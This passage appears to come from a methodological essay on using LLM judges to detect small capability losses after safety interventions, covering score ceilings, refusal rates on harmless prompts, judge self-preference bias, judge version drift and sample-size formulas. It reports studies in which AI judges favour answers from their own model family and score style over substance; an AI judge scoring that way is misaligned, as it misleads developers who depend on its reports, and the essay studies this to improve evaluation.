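Suppose scores are capped at 10, and without the cap they would follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5. An intervention lowers the mean of these uncapped scores by 0.3. If the uncapped mean starts at 9.5, 63% of answers are below the cap before the intervention and 70% after it, so the mean recorded score falls by about 0.20. If the uncapped mean starts at 12, only 9% of answers are below the cap before the intervention and 13% after it, so the mean recorded score falls by about 0.03.

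The smaller fall makes the problem look worse than it is, because the cap also reduces the variation in scores. The table shows how many items a paired comparison would need for 80% power if the two versions' latent scores correlated at 0.85.

| Scale | Mean score before | Fall in mean score | Standard deviation of differences | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, latent mean 9.5 | 9.50 | 0.30 | 0.82 | about 60 |
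| Cap at 10, latent mean 9.5 | 9.12 | 0.20 | 0.65 | about 85 |
| Cap at 10, latent mean 12 | 9.94 | 0.03 | 0.25 | about 450 |

With a latent mean of 12, the cap hides nearly nine tenths of the loss. The test then needs about eight times as many items as it would without a cap, which is far more than the 80 questions in MT-Bench. It would need 84 times as many if the cap did not also shrink the standard deviation of the differences.

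The figure of 450 also depends heavily on the scores varying very little. Suppose the judge misreads one answer in 200 and gives it a 4. Such errors would raise the number of items needed from about 85 to 135 with a latent mean of 9.5, and from 450 to about 3,000 with a latent mean of 12.

A cap hides small losses spread over many answers much better than large losses in a few. If one answer in 30 lost nine points, for an average latent loss of 0.3, the mean score would fall by about 0.23 even with a latent mean of 12.

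Whether the hidden loss matters depends on why the scores are so high. An answer to an arithmetic question can't be better than correct, so a top score may not hide any loss. But medical advice may get a 10 only because the judge found nothing to criticize, even if the advice could be better.

### How crowded the scores are

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges score pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts on scales of 1–5 and 1–10. GPT-4 had preferred one answer in each pair. Each judge scored every answer ten times at temperature 0.7. The most consistent judges gave an answer its most frequent score only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%. On the 1–10 scale, the preferred answers often averaged above 8, and two of the larger judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

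The crowding is more extreme in *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026). Five models summarized scientific papers, government reports and patents, and a judge rated the summaries from 1 to 10. For hallucination, where 10 means nothing is made up, every model averaged at least 9.972 on every dataset. If the judge used whole numbers, fewer than 3% of the summaries scored below 10. Doubling every deduction would have lowered any average by at most 0.028.

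These models may really have made up very little, and the scores alone can't show whether the judge missed anything. But the hallucination score fell sharply, by about five points on average, when the models had to summarize several related documents in 100 words. Fahimi and colleagues think the judge mistook omitted details for made-up ones. A safety intervention that shortened a model's summaries could therefore make the model look less truthful.

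In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the crowding clearly came from the judges. They rated ten solutions to each research-level maths problem, and half of the solutions were wrong. All the judges had the same instructions, which explained each part of the 1–10 scale. Two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale, but scores from two Qwen3 judges, especially the larger one, crowded near 10.

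The crowding did little harm to the ranking of solutions. The larger Qwen3 judge scored a correct solution above a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 71% for the larger GPT-OSS judge, counting ties as half. Son and colleagues ran each judge 64 times per solution, and an average over 64 runs can distinguish a solution that always gets a 10 from one that sometimes gets an 8. Repeated scoring can therefore recover some of the information lost to crowding, but running a judge 64 times per answer takes a lot of compute.

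### Changing the scale

The obvious remedy is a scale with more steps. Girrbach and colleagues' results show how much this helps. Averaged over their 12 judges, the scores for the two answers in each pair compared as follows:

| Scale | Preferred answer scored higher | Tie | Rejected answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 34% | 53% | 13% |
| 1–10 | 43% | 36% | 21% |

The wider scale removed about a third of the ties. The share of pairs in the right order rose by nine percentage points, but the share in the wrong order rose by eight. Most of the new distinctions were therefore little better than guesses, at least by GPT-4's standard.

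Some judges also use only some of the values on their scale. Choi and colleagues note that one judge may use all five values of a five-point scale while another effectively uses three. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Its scores tied for 66.5% of pairs of reasonable answers to the same prompt, while the reference labels tied for only 16.1%.

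*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 scales, keeping the answers and the rest of the prompt the same. On a scale of 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave full marks to 78.9% of 2,284 of its own answers. Many of these were correct answers to maths and science questions and deserved full marks. But its average score was also high on Arena-Hard, whose prompts are more open-ended, at 97.4% of the maximum. The Arena-Hard average was 93.3% on the scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100 and 93.9% on 0 to 1,000, so the longer scales left no more room at the top than the scale of 0 to 10.

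The drop from 97.4% to 93.3% equals 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, four times the 0.1-point loss in the earlier example. Both versions of a model therefore need to be scored on the same scale.

Unusual endpoints can make the crowding less obvious without removing it. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 58.5% of the answers a 7.0, so the scores crowded at a round number 80% of the way up the scale instead of at the top. When Kim and colleagues then told it to give the maximum to fully correct or excellent answers, the scores agreed much better with those on the 0–5 scale, but 95.4% of the answers to one set of maths problems got full marks.

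### Refusals and the bottom of the scale

A refusal is usually at the other end of the scale. Suppose a model refuses 1% of harmless prompts before an intervention and 2% after it, and the judge gives each refusal a 1 and every other answer a 9:

mean before = 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 1 = 8.92

mean after = 0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × 1 = 8.84

If the model refuses one more request in a hundred, the mean falls by 0.08. It would fall by almost the same amount if the model refused no more often but every answer became 0.08 points worse. A developer can't use the mean to tell these losses apart, although the extra refusals leave some people with no help at all. The refusals may also be easier to fix, because the developer can look for the requests that the model now refuses.

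The mean stays the same if refusals double and the remaining answers score 0.08 points higher because they are longer or better formatted.

When most answers score 10, changes in the mean come mainly from refusals. A new refusal lowers a score by nine points, while most of a slight decline in other answers doesn't show because scores are capped at 10. A stable mean close to 10 is therefore better evidence that refusals haven't increased than that the answers are still as good.

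For these reasons, a developer should report the refusal rate on harmless prompts separately from the quality of the answers. Counting refusals also requires fewer prompts. If 1% of prompts change from an answer to a refusal and none change back, an exact McNemar's test needs about 800 prompts for 80% power. A test on the mean judge score would need about 1,700 if each score had a random error of 0.6 points, because the judge's errors on all the other answers add noise.

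The quality comparison should include only prompts that both versions answered. If the new version refuses the prompts on which the old one did worst, its average over the remaining prompts will be higher even if no answer improved.

A floor can also hide changes in refusals. If a model already refuses 90% of the borderline requests in a test, only the other 10% can become refusals. And if the judge gives every refusal a 1, the score won't change when the model stops explaining its refusals or suggesting alternatives.

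### Harder prompts

Harder prompts lower the latent scores, so fewer answers reach the cap. In the capped-scale example, lowering the latent mean from 12 to 9.5 reduces the number of items needed from about 450 to 85.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* compared prompt sets using the same judges and scoring instructions. It tested 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each). Differences between the systems accounted for 19.2% of the variation in scores on Arena-Hard prompts but only 4.5% on MT-Bench prompts, though the samples were small (17 and 42 prompts). Among only the ten leading models, the share was 1.9–4.2% on three of the four prompt sets. Two versions of one model would usually be even more alike.

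Hard prompts also don't stay hard for long. GPT-5-mini scored 97.4% on Arena-Hard, although that score may be inflated because the model judged its own answers. A developer can instead select prompts that separate models well, whether or not the prompts are hard.

The main drawback of a harder test is that judges make more mistakes on harder questions. Son and colleagues found that the gap between the average scores for correct and wrong solutions shrank sharply as the problems got harder. The judge can therefore still miss a loss of capability even when scores are no longer capped. Hard prompts are also less typical of everyday use, so they may not reveal a decline in simple answers.

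### Choosing the better answer

A judge that picks the better of two answers doesn't need to place them on a scale. If it could detect the latent difference in the earlier example even when both answers deserve a 10, the new version would win only about 36% of the comparisons. About 95 items would be enough to detect this, wherever the scale was capped.

Judges can often tell apart answers that they score the same. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, but it declared a tie in only 3.9% when it compared them directly. When the scores had tied but one answer was better according to the reference labels, GPT-5 chose that answer 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% for the smallest differences to 94.1% for the largest. *GenArena* (2026) reports that a small vision-language judge gave tied scores to 23.5% of pairs of edited images,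 and cites this as a reason to compare images directly.

Comparing answers in pairs can lose its advantage once the extra tokens it uses are counted. When Landesberg gave judges a fixed number of tokens to choose among four answers, comparing every pair worked worse than scoring each answer once. This matters less for a safety intervention, because there are only two versions to compare.

Position bias is harder to avoid. In the pairwise part of *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. That is larger than the median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons, which was 7.0 points. The bias also differed between systems, reaching 25 points for one, so the judge needs to see each pair in both orders.

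Asking a judge to pick a winner can also exaggerate a trivial difference. Yagubyan's two judges gave the paired answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart, and neither difference was significant. When the judges had to pick a winner, their choice often changed between runs. A consistent preference for something irrelevant is worse, because it doesn't average out. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found an example in judges of recorded speech. Adding a second of silence to each end of a clip hardly changed one judge's scores, but in direct comparisons that judge chose the padded clip only 6.9% of the time. Other judges did not show such a clear effect.

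A win rate also gives a refusal no more weight than a slightly clumsier sentence. If two versions are otherwise equal and the new one refuses 1% more of the prompts, its win rate falls only from 50% to 49.5%. A barely noticeable decline in every answer could lower it by ten points or more. Pairwise choice is therefore better at detecting slight declines that the top of the scale hides, but it is a poor measure of their size and can easily miss new refusals.

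### Detailed rubrics

Scores can crowd together even when the judge has a description of each level of the scale, as all of Son and colleagues' judges did. Checking specific points separately is more promising. Fahimi and colleagues had a model list the facts, questions and details in each source document, then checked which of them each summary kept. On a set of contracts, the average hallucination scores of eight models differed by only 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the share of details their summaries kept ranged from 0.14 to 0.46.

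A wider spread doesn't prove that the new scores are more accurate. Fahimi and colleagues have not yet tested whether people prefer the higher-scoring summaries. On another dataset, seven of the eight models kept more details than the human-written summaries, perhaps because people leave out details on purpose. A checklist also has a maximum score, and a model that satisfies every item can still get worse in ways the list doesn't cover.

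Judges also make mistakes on individual criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict. On all seven sets of graded criteria, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. When Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Adding judges may therefore not catch a capability loss that one of them misses.

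Reference answers can also help. *Ask Which, Not How Good* scored the same MT-Bench answers with a generic rubric and with MT-Bench's own method, which uses a different prompt, a 1–10 scale and reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding. The share of variation due to differences between systems rose from 4.8% with the generic rubric to 8.4% with MT-Bench's method. The experiment changed all three features at once, so it can't show which one mattered. Someone also has to write the reference answers, and open-ended requests may have no suitable one.

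### Scores from token probabilities

Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. A developer can use these probabilities to compute an expected score:

expected score = sum of (score × its probability)

In the earlier temperature example, the expected score would show the fall from 8.4 to 8.2 that the most likely score did not reflect. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the same argument for expected scores in general.

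*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the expected score with the most likely score in 120 cases, and the expected score was more accurate in 92 of them. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) had models rate political texts for qualities such as negativity. With five examples in the prompt, expected scores were at least as reliable as pairwise comparisons on all three datasets, so pairwise comparison isn't always the better remedy.

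The benefit of expected scores depends heavily on the judge. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, they raised the share of pairs that Llama 3.3 70B put in the right order from 76% to 80%, but lowered it from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B. They failed completely for Prometheus, which didn't follow the instruction to output only a number. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, rounding Jev's expected score to the nearest level was more accurate than taking its most likely answer on four of the seven sets of graded criteria. For a second classifier, rounding was clearly better on two sets and clearly worse on two.

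An expected score still can't exceed 10. If the judge puts nearly all the probability on a 10 for both versions, the difference between their scores will be tiny. Girrbach and colleagues point out that developers can stretch such scores over a wider range. Stretching them makes the numbers easier to read, but it multiplies the loss and the noise equally, so the loss is no easier to detect.

There are also practical obstacles to using token probabilities. According to *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so some scores could be missing. A program also has to find the token that contains the score, which is harder when the judge's reasoning includes other numbers, as in "Step 2". Asking for reasoning first may make the probabilities less useful. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*,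 expected scores were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases, perhaps because the written reasoning had already determined the score.

For pairwise choices, a developer can ask the judge for the probability that one answer is better. In Landesberg's study, these stated probabilities differed from the judge's accuracy by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities.

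## Whether a score means the same for different models

If a judge gives one model an average of 8.5 and another 8.4, the first model may be better, or the judge may be biased in its favor. The comparison is fair only if the scores have measurement invariance, which psychologists also need when they give one test to different groups of people.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers can't take this property for granted in tests of language models. They use the psychologist William Meredith's definition, which requires that test takers with the same true level of a trait have the same distribution of scores whatever group they belong to. For a judge, a simple version is a straight line:

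score = intercept + slope × quality + error

The intercept contains any points the judge adds or subtracts regardless of quality. The slope is how much the score rises when quality rises by one point. The judge is invariant if the intercept, the slope and the spread of the errors are the same for every model.

Suppose the line relating quality to judge score has a slope of 1 for two model families, but an intercept of 0 for family A and 0.3 for family B. A family B model with a quality of 8.3 then scores 8.6, above a family A model whose quality and score are both 8.5. A difference in slope is harder to correct. If family B instead has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 2.5, an answer with a quality of 9 scores 9 if it comes from family A and 7 if it comes from family B. An answer with a quality of 3 scores 3 from family A and 4 from family B. If the two families are equally good, family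 A will therefore look better on easy questions and family B on hard ones.

Tests with checkable answers can have a similar problem. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on law could raise its average without making it more capable in general, and a model could get much worse at chemistry while its average barely changed. Each answer would still be marked correctly, but the average would no longer reflect the same mix of abilities in the models being compared.

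### The same model before and after

A before-and-after comparison is easier than a comparison of two families. If the slope stays the same, the average scores differ by:

change in score = change in intercept + slope × change in quality

If a judge always gives a model family 0.3 extra points, the original and changed versions both get them, so the bonus cancels out when their scores are compared. *CapTrack* (2026), which measures what models forget during further training, relies on this argument when it compares versions of a model under identical judging conditions. But *CapTrack* chose its judge by comparing candidate judges on answers from the unmodified Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which can't show whether the judge's bias is the same for the changed versions.

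The slope doesn't cancel out. With a slope of 0.5, a loss of 0.1 appears as 0.05.

The intercept can also change with the model's style. Suppose a safety intervention lowers true quality from 8.5 to 8.4 and makes the answers more polite and better organized. The judge has a slope of 1, gives this family 0.3 extra points, and likes the new style enough to add another 0.1 on average:

score before = 0.3 + 8.5 = 8.8

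score after = 0.3 + 0.1 + 8.4 = 8.8

If a safety intervention makes answers worse by 0.1 points on average, but the judge favors the new style by 0.1, the average score doesn't change. That style bonus could come from an extra half point on every fifth answer, which few people would notice when reading the scores. If the judge instead disliked the new style by 0.1, the loss would look twice as large as it is.

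Caveats could easily have this opposite effect. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) studied LLMs that evaluate job interviews and found that confident answers scored 3.276 on average and hedged ones 2.610. All the models tested gave hedged answers lower scores. With a penalty of that size, an intervention that added hedging to 15% of answers would lower the average by 0.1 even if the answers were just as useful. Judges may treat hedging differently in medical or legal advice, where it is often appropriate.

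The effect of a new style on a score also depends on the judge. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities. After two judges with severe position bias were excluded, judges that disagreed about the better answer still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. They differed more in how much each quality counted. In weights estimated from the judges' choices, Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness, and Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness. An intervention that made a model warmer but less accurate might therefore raise its score with one judge and lower it with another.

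### Judges that favor their own family

A judge that gives high scores to its own answers may be biased, or the answers may be good. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated these explanations with a regression that uses human scores as the measure of quality. In simplified form:

judge's score = judge's intercept + judge's slope × human score + self bonus + family bonus + error

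A judge's self bonus raises the scores of only the answers it wrote, and its family bonus raises the scores of only the answers from related models. In one study, nine models answered 596 prompts and rated all the answers on six qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. Three trained people also rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, and judges from the GPT and Claude families favored answers from related models. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers more harshly than others.

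The self bonus was roughly 0.02 on a scale where most averages were between 0.90 and 1.0. That is about 0.2 on a ten-point scale, or twice the loss in the example, so it could easily change which of two model families scores higher.

The human scores were noisy, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.28. The noise makes it harder for the regression to account fully for quality, so it may count some deserved praise as bias. But the results were similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from other language models. The regression also assumes that judges and people have the same preferences about style and length, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues warn that it can misjudge self-bias if those preferences differ.

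Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a related bias in choices between two answers. Judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments. Measuring bias by how much more often a judge supports its own family than the others can confuse bias with answer quality. Qwen's judge had a bias of 16 percentage points by this measure and Yi's had almost none, but Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study and Yi's the weakest.

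Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Yi's answers won 49.7% of comparisons under the Yi judge and 42.1% under the other three, counting ties as half a win. Answers from all four model families scored higher under their own family's judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for people's verdicts on a subset of the answers. The study may understate the effect, because 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order of the answers was swapped, and it counted those as ties.

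Familiarity may explain part of the bias. Each token of text from a judge's own family was, on average, about twice as predictable to the judge as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this predictability to their statistical model, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%, though they caution that this doesn't prove a cause. If familiarity matters, a safety intervention could change the family bonus. For example, fine-tuning on safe responses written by the judge or a related model could make the new version's answers more familiar to the judge than the old version's. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

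Recent models still favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For answers from the judge's model family, the gap was 1.27 places, but that figure includes the judge's own answers, so it doesn't show that judges also favour other models in their family.

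The eight judges gave their own answers an average rank of about 3.4. They can't all be right, because the true ranks of eight answers must average 4.5. Doctors had not yet checked the rankings, so any one judge could still be right about its own answer.

Neither hiding the models' names nor removing the scoring rubric reduced the bias, which was slightly smaller when the judges saw the names. A judge that is strict with every model can also favor its own answers and still give them low scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale.

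These studies' evidence on length is also mixed. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after they accounted for which model wrote it, though longer answers may simply have been more complete. Longer answers also got higher scores in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, but the link nearly disappeared once the regression included human scores.

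### The same essays, scored by twelve judges

The most thorough study of severity is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026). It uses essays written by students, not models, so a judge's preference for its own model family can't affect the scores. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data, then had each of 12 judges from four providers score 977 Portuguese essays and 1,400 English ones at least three times. Including additional checks, the study made 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

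The Portuguese essays were practice for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which has a scale of 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points higher than the human graders on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. The correlations didn't show the 219-point gap between these two judges because a correlation doesn't change when a judge takes the same number of points off every essay.

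On the four sets of English essays, the strictest and most lenient judges were 15–33% of the scale apart, while two trained raters differed by no more than 1%. The extremes of a large group are naturally further apart than two people, but by a fairer measure of spread, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters.

The judges' severity also varied with essay quality. On the Portuguese essays, they averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest. This compression of the scale is partly a statistical artifact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that the graders overrated, and almost any second grader would score that group lower. To avoid the artifact, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges compressed the scale on two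 of the four sets, did not compress it on a third, and stretched it on the fourth.

This compression matters more for a before-and-after comparison than the 219-point spread does. A constant offset cancels out if the same judge scores both versions, but compression means the slope is below 1, so the judge understates a real loss. Adding a fixed correction to every score doesn't fix this.

#### New versions of a judge

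Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the Portuguese essays. All five changes were larger than chance would explain:

| Change of judge | Shift out of 1,000 | Equivalent out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −1.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +1.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.71 |

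Even the smallest shift is almost twice the 0.1-point loss in the example. A developer who scored the old version of a model with Sonnet 4.5 and the new one with Sonnet 4.6 could see a large drop even if the model hadn't changed.

The judge's agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected new versions to change severity but not agreement. A fall in agreement can therefore be a warning, but it doesn't show how far the scores moved. Scoring a fixed set of essays with both versions of the judge measures that shift. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts with at least 86% power, and the smallest shift needed about 100. By the same method, detecting a shift of 10 points, or 0.1 on a ten-point scale, with 80% power would take roughly 170 to 850 essays, depending on how much the shift varies between essays.

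#### Calibration and repeated scoring

Averaging repeated scores made them more stable but no more accurate. Calibrating each judge on 100 essays with human scores reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. The error remained large because the judges and human graders disagreed about individual essays as well as about the overall level.

Sunkavalli also tested whether a judge's overall impression of an essay affects its scores for separate qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect. The planned comparison suggested that judges might show a stronger halo effect than trained people, but a better-matched comparison gave no credible evidence of that. Scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the effect in the six cheaper judges. A developer who wants separate scores for correctness and tone should probably use a separate call for each.

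The study used only one hosting platform, and the judges had no room to reason before giving a score, which might change their severity. The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from practice websites that don't identify their graders. Different human scores would shift every judge by the same amount, so the 219-point spread between judges would remain.

### A new judge or a new rubric

A newer judge isn't always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared judges from two model lines on four datasets. Moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 4-billion-parameter version clearly improved accuracy on two datasets. No other step between neighbouring models, including every step between MiniMax releases, made a significant difference to accuracy after correction for multiple tests. No judge was the best on every dataset. On three of the datasets,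 judges only pick the better of two answers, so judges with the same accuracy could still differ greatly in how harshly they score.

The rubric can also change a judge's severity. In Sunkavalli's study, paraphrasing the rubric changed the order of the judges from lenient to strict considerably in English but barely in Portuguese. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones moved some judges' averages by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. A measurement of a judge's severity with one rubric therefore can't be reused with another.

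In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested how LLM judges' verdicts respond to changes in a safety policy's wording and to changes in its meaning. The judges read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether each agent had followed the policy. Three annotators confirmed that some of the rewritten policies meant the same as the original. Judges sometimes change their verdicts when rerun with the same policy, so Weng and colleagues subtracted that rate. The largest remaining effect of an equivalent rewrite was in Gemini 3 Flash, where restructuring the policy's sentences changed another 10.4% of verdicts. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed another 9.1% in DeepSeek-V3.2. Equivalent rewrites caused no extra changes in the strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. Verdicts should change when the policy's meaning does, and switching from a strict policy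 to a lenient one changed 32–71% of them across the judges.

These were verdicts of safe or unsafe, so they don't show how much rewording the judge's instructions would change a helpfulness score. But even a judge that ignores harmless rewording will score differently when the instructions change in substance. A rubric that rewards appropriate caution will favor a version with more caveats, and one that rewards direct answers will penalize it. The developer has to decide which rubric is right for the users before seeing the scores, or the choice could determine the result.

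Safety judges validated on one model's outputs can also be less accurate on those of other models, including models with added defences, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). A developer therefore needs to check the judge on answers from the model both with and without the safety intervention.

### Checks and what they leave behind

The simplest precaution is to freeze the judge, which means scoring both versions of the model with the same judge version, rubric and settings. In Sunkavalli's study, even changing the temperature from 0.7 to 0 moved severity by up to 9 points out of 1,000, or almost 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The developer should also keep the old model's answers, so that a new judge can score both sets if the old judge becomes unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study. Freezing keeps the standard from shifting between rounds, but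 it doesn't remove the judge's bias toward the new model's style.

Using judges from several families makes the result depend less on any one family's preferences. Awuni and colleagues found that panels in which one judge was related to one of the candidates reached different outcomes from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. This risk is smaller when both candidates are versions of one model. If some judges say that the new version is better and others that it is worse, the developer has good reason to suspect that the judges' tastes differ. But agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the judges may like the same polished tone. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that mixed panels were less accurate than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent.

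A more direct test is to score answers with the same content in different styles. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) used GPT-4o to polish some answers without changing any facts and to lengthen others by about 50% without adding any. A developer could rewrite the old version's answers in the new version's style and estimate the style bonus from the average difference in score between the originals and the rewrites.

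People need to check that such rewrites keep the content. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports such a check for 320 pairs of scientific ideas and rewrites. Checking is especially hard with caveats. Adding "this may not apply to you" to medical advice changes what the advice claims, and it can make the answer better or worse. The rewriting model also has its own style, which may raise the judge's scores. Even when a rewrite keeps the content exactly, its quality may differ from the original's, because clear writing is part of a good answer.

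A developer can try to remove the style bonus instead of measuring it, either by rewriting both versions' answers in one standard style or by adjusting for style statistically, as AlpacaEval does for length. A statistical adjustment corrects only for the features it includes. Awuni and colleagues controlled for a general measure of style similarity but note that it does not capture individual features such as lists or hedging. Both methods can also remove something of value. If an intervention makes condolence letters colder, rewriting them all in the same tone hides the loss the developer is trying to detect.

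Many of a judge's errors are also unrelated to style. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined 72 student solutions that a judge had misgraded by at least two points. After the researchers rewrote the solutions in a standard format, 88.9% of the grades were still off by at least two points. The judge apparently had trouble with the reasoning itself.

Human scores allow a test of the bias that matters most here. The developer can use Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression with a bonus for the new version in place of the self and family bonuses:

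judge's score = intercept + slope × human score + version bonus + error

If the version bonus is clearly above zero, the judge scores the new version too high relative to human scores, and correcting its scores with human labels can remove the difference. An estimate near zero is reassuring only if its margin of error is much smaller than the loss the developer wants to detect. Noise in the human scores can also make a real loss look like a bias against the new version. The regression can't detect a bias that people share with the judge.

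## How many items are needed to detect a small loss

Even a judge that treats both versions of a model alike will miss a small loss if it scores too few answers. The number of items needed depends on the size of the loss, how much the scores vary, and how often the developer is willing to be wrong. The developer can use one formula to calculate this number from those three quantities before running the test.

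### The sample-size formula

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A developer wants to know how a model would perform on the larger set, so variation in the score due to which questions were chosen counts as error.

Suppose both versions of a model answer the same n questions, and the developer subtracts the old score from the new one on each. If these differences have a standard deviation of SD, their mean has a standard error of SD/√n. At the usual two-sided 5% level, a measured loss is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true loss were exactly that large, about half of all tests would fall short by chance. For 80% power, the true loss has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total:

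minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × SD / √n

items needed = (2.8 × SD / loss)²

Halving the loss therefore quadruples the number of items.

The formula is already for a paired comparison, because SD describes the differences on the same questions. If the scores of each version have variance V and the correlation between them is r, then:

variance of the differences = V + V − 2rV = 2V(1 − r)

Suppose each version's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the correlation (r) between the two versions' scores on the same questions is 0.72. The differences between those scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Detecting an average loss of 0.1 points takes 1,764 questions if both versions answer the same ones. If they answer different questions, r is zero and the test takes about 6,270 questions for each version.

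The standard deviation of 1.5 is an assumption, because Zou and colleagues report only average MT-Bench scores for their circuit breakers, and averages aren't enough to calculate a standard deviation. Indirect evidence suggests that 1.5 is plausible. On the 80 questions of MT-Bench, it implies a standard error of 0.17, so the average scores of two equally good models would differ by 0.3 or more in about 7% of comparisons. Dutta and colleagues saw gains of about that size in compressed models and attributed them to noise.

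Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured how much pairing reduces the number of items needed on tests with right-or-wrong answers. In 40 comparisons among five small models, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. This ratio closely followed the theoretical value of 1/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same items. It should therefore be larger for two versions of one model, which tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Kotawala attributes the unpaired sample-size formula to Miller, but Miller's formula is paired.

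Kotawala also checked that the formula works on real results. For three pairs of models, random samples of the recommended size showed a significant difference 80–83% of the time.

Ordinary power calculators can give the wrong answer here. Several of them, including G*Power, return the number of items per group for an unpaired test. Multiplying that number by (1 − r) gives too few items because it leaves out the variance of one of the two models. In Kotawala's example, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation r of 0.30, this shortcut gives 515 items, but the correct number is 1,028.

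A paired test also requires each model's score on every item. In *evalci*, a software library for such tests, Chandrahas (2026) compared nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions using only their published averages, so the comparison had to be unpaired. Three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A paired test might have confirmed some of them if developers had published the scores for each item.

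### What the usual benchmarks can detect

The table shows the smallest loss in average rating that a paired test would detect with 80% power. The first three rows match the sizes of MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, although the last two benchmarks normally report win rates, not ratings.

| Questions | SD of 1.0 | SD of 1.5 | SD of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
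| 805 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
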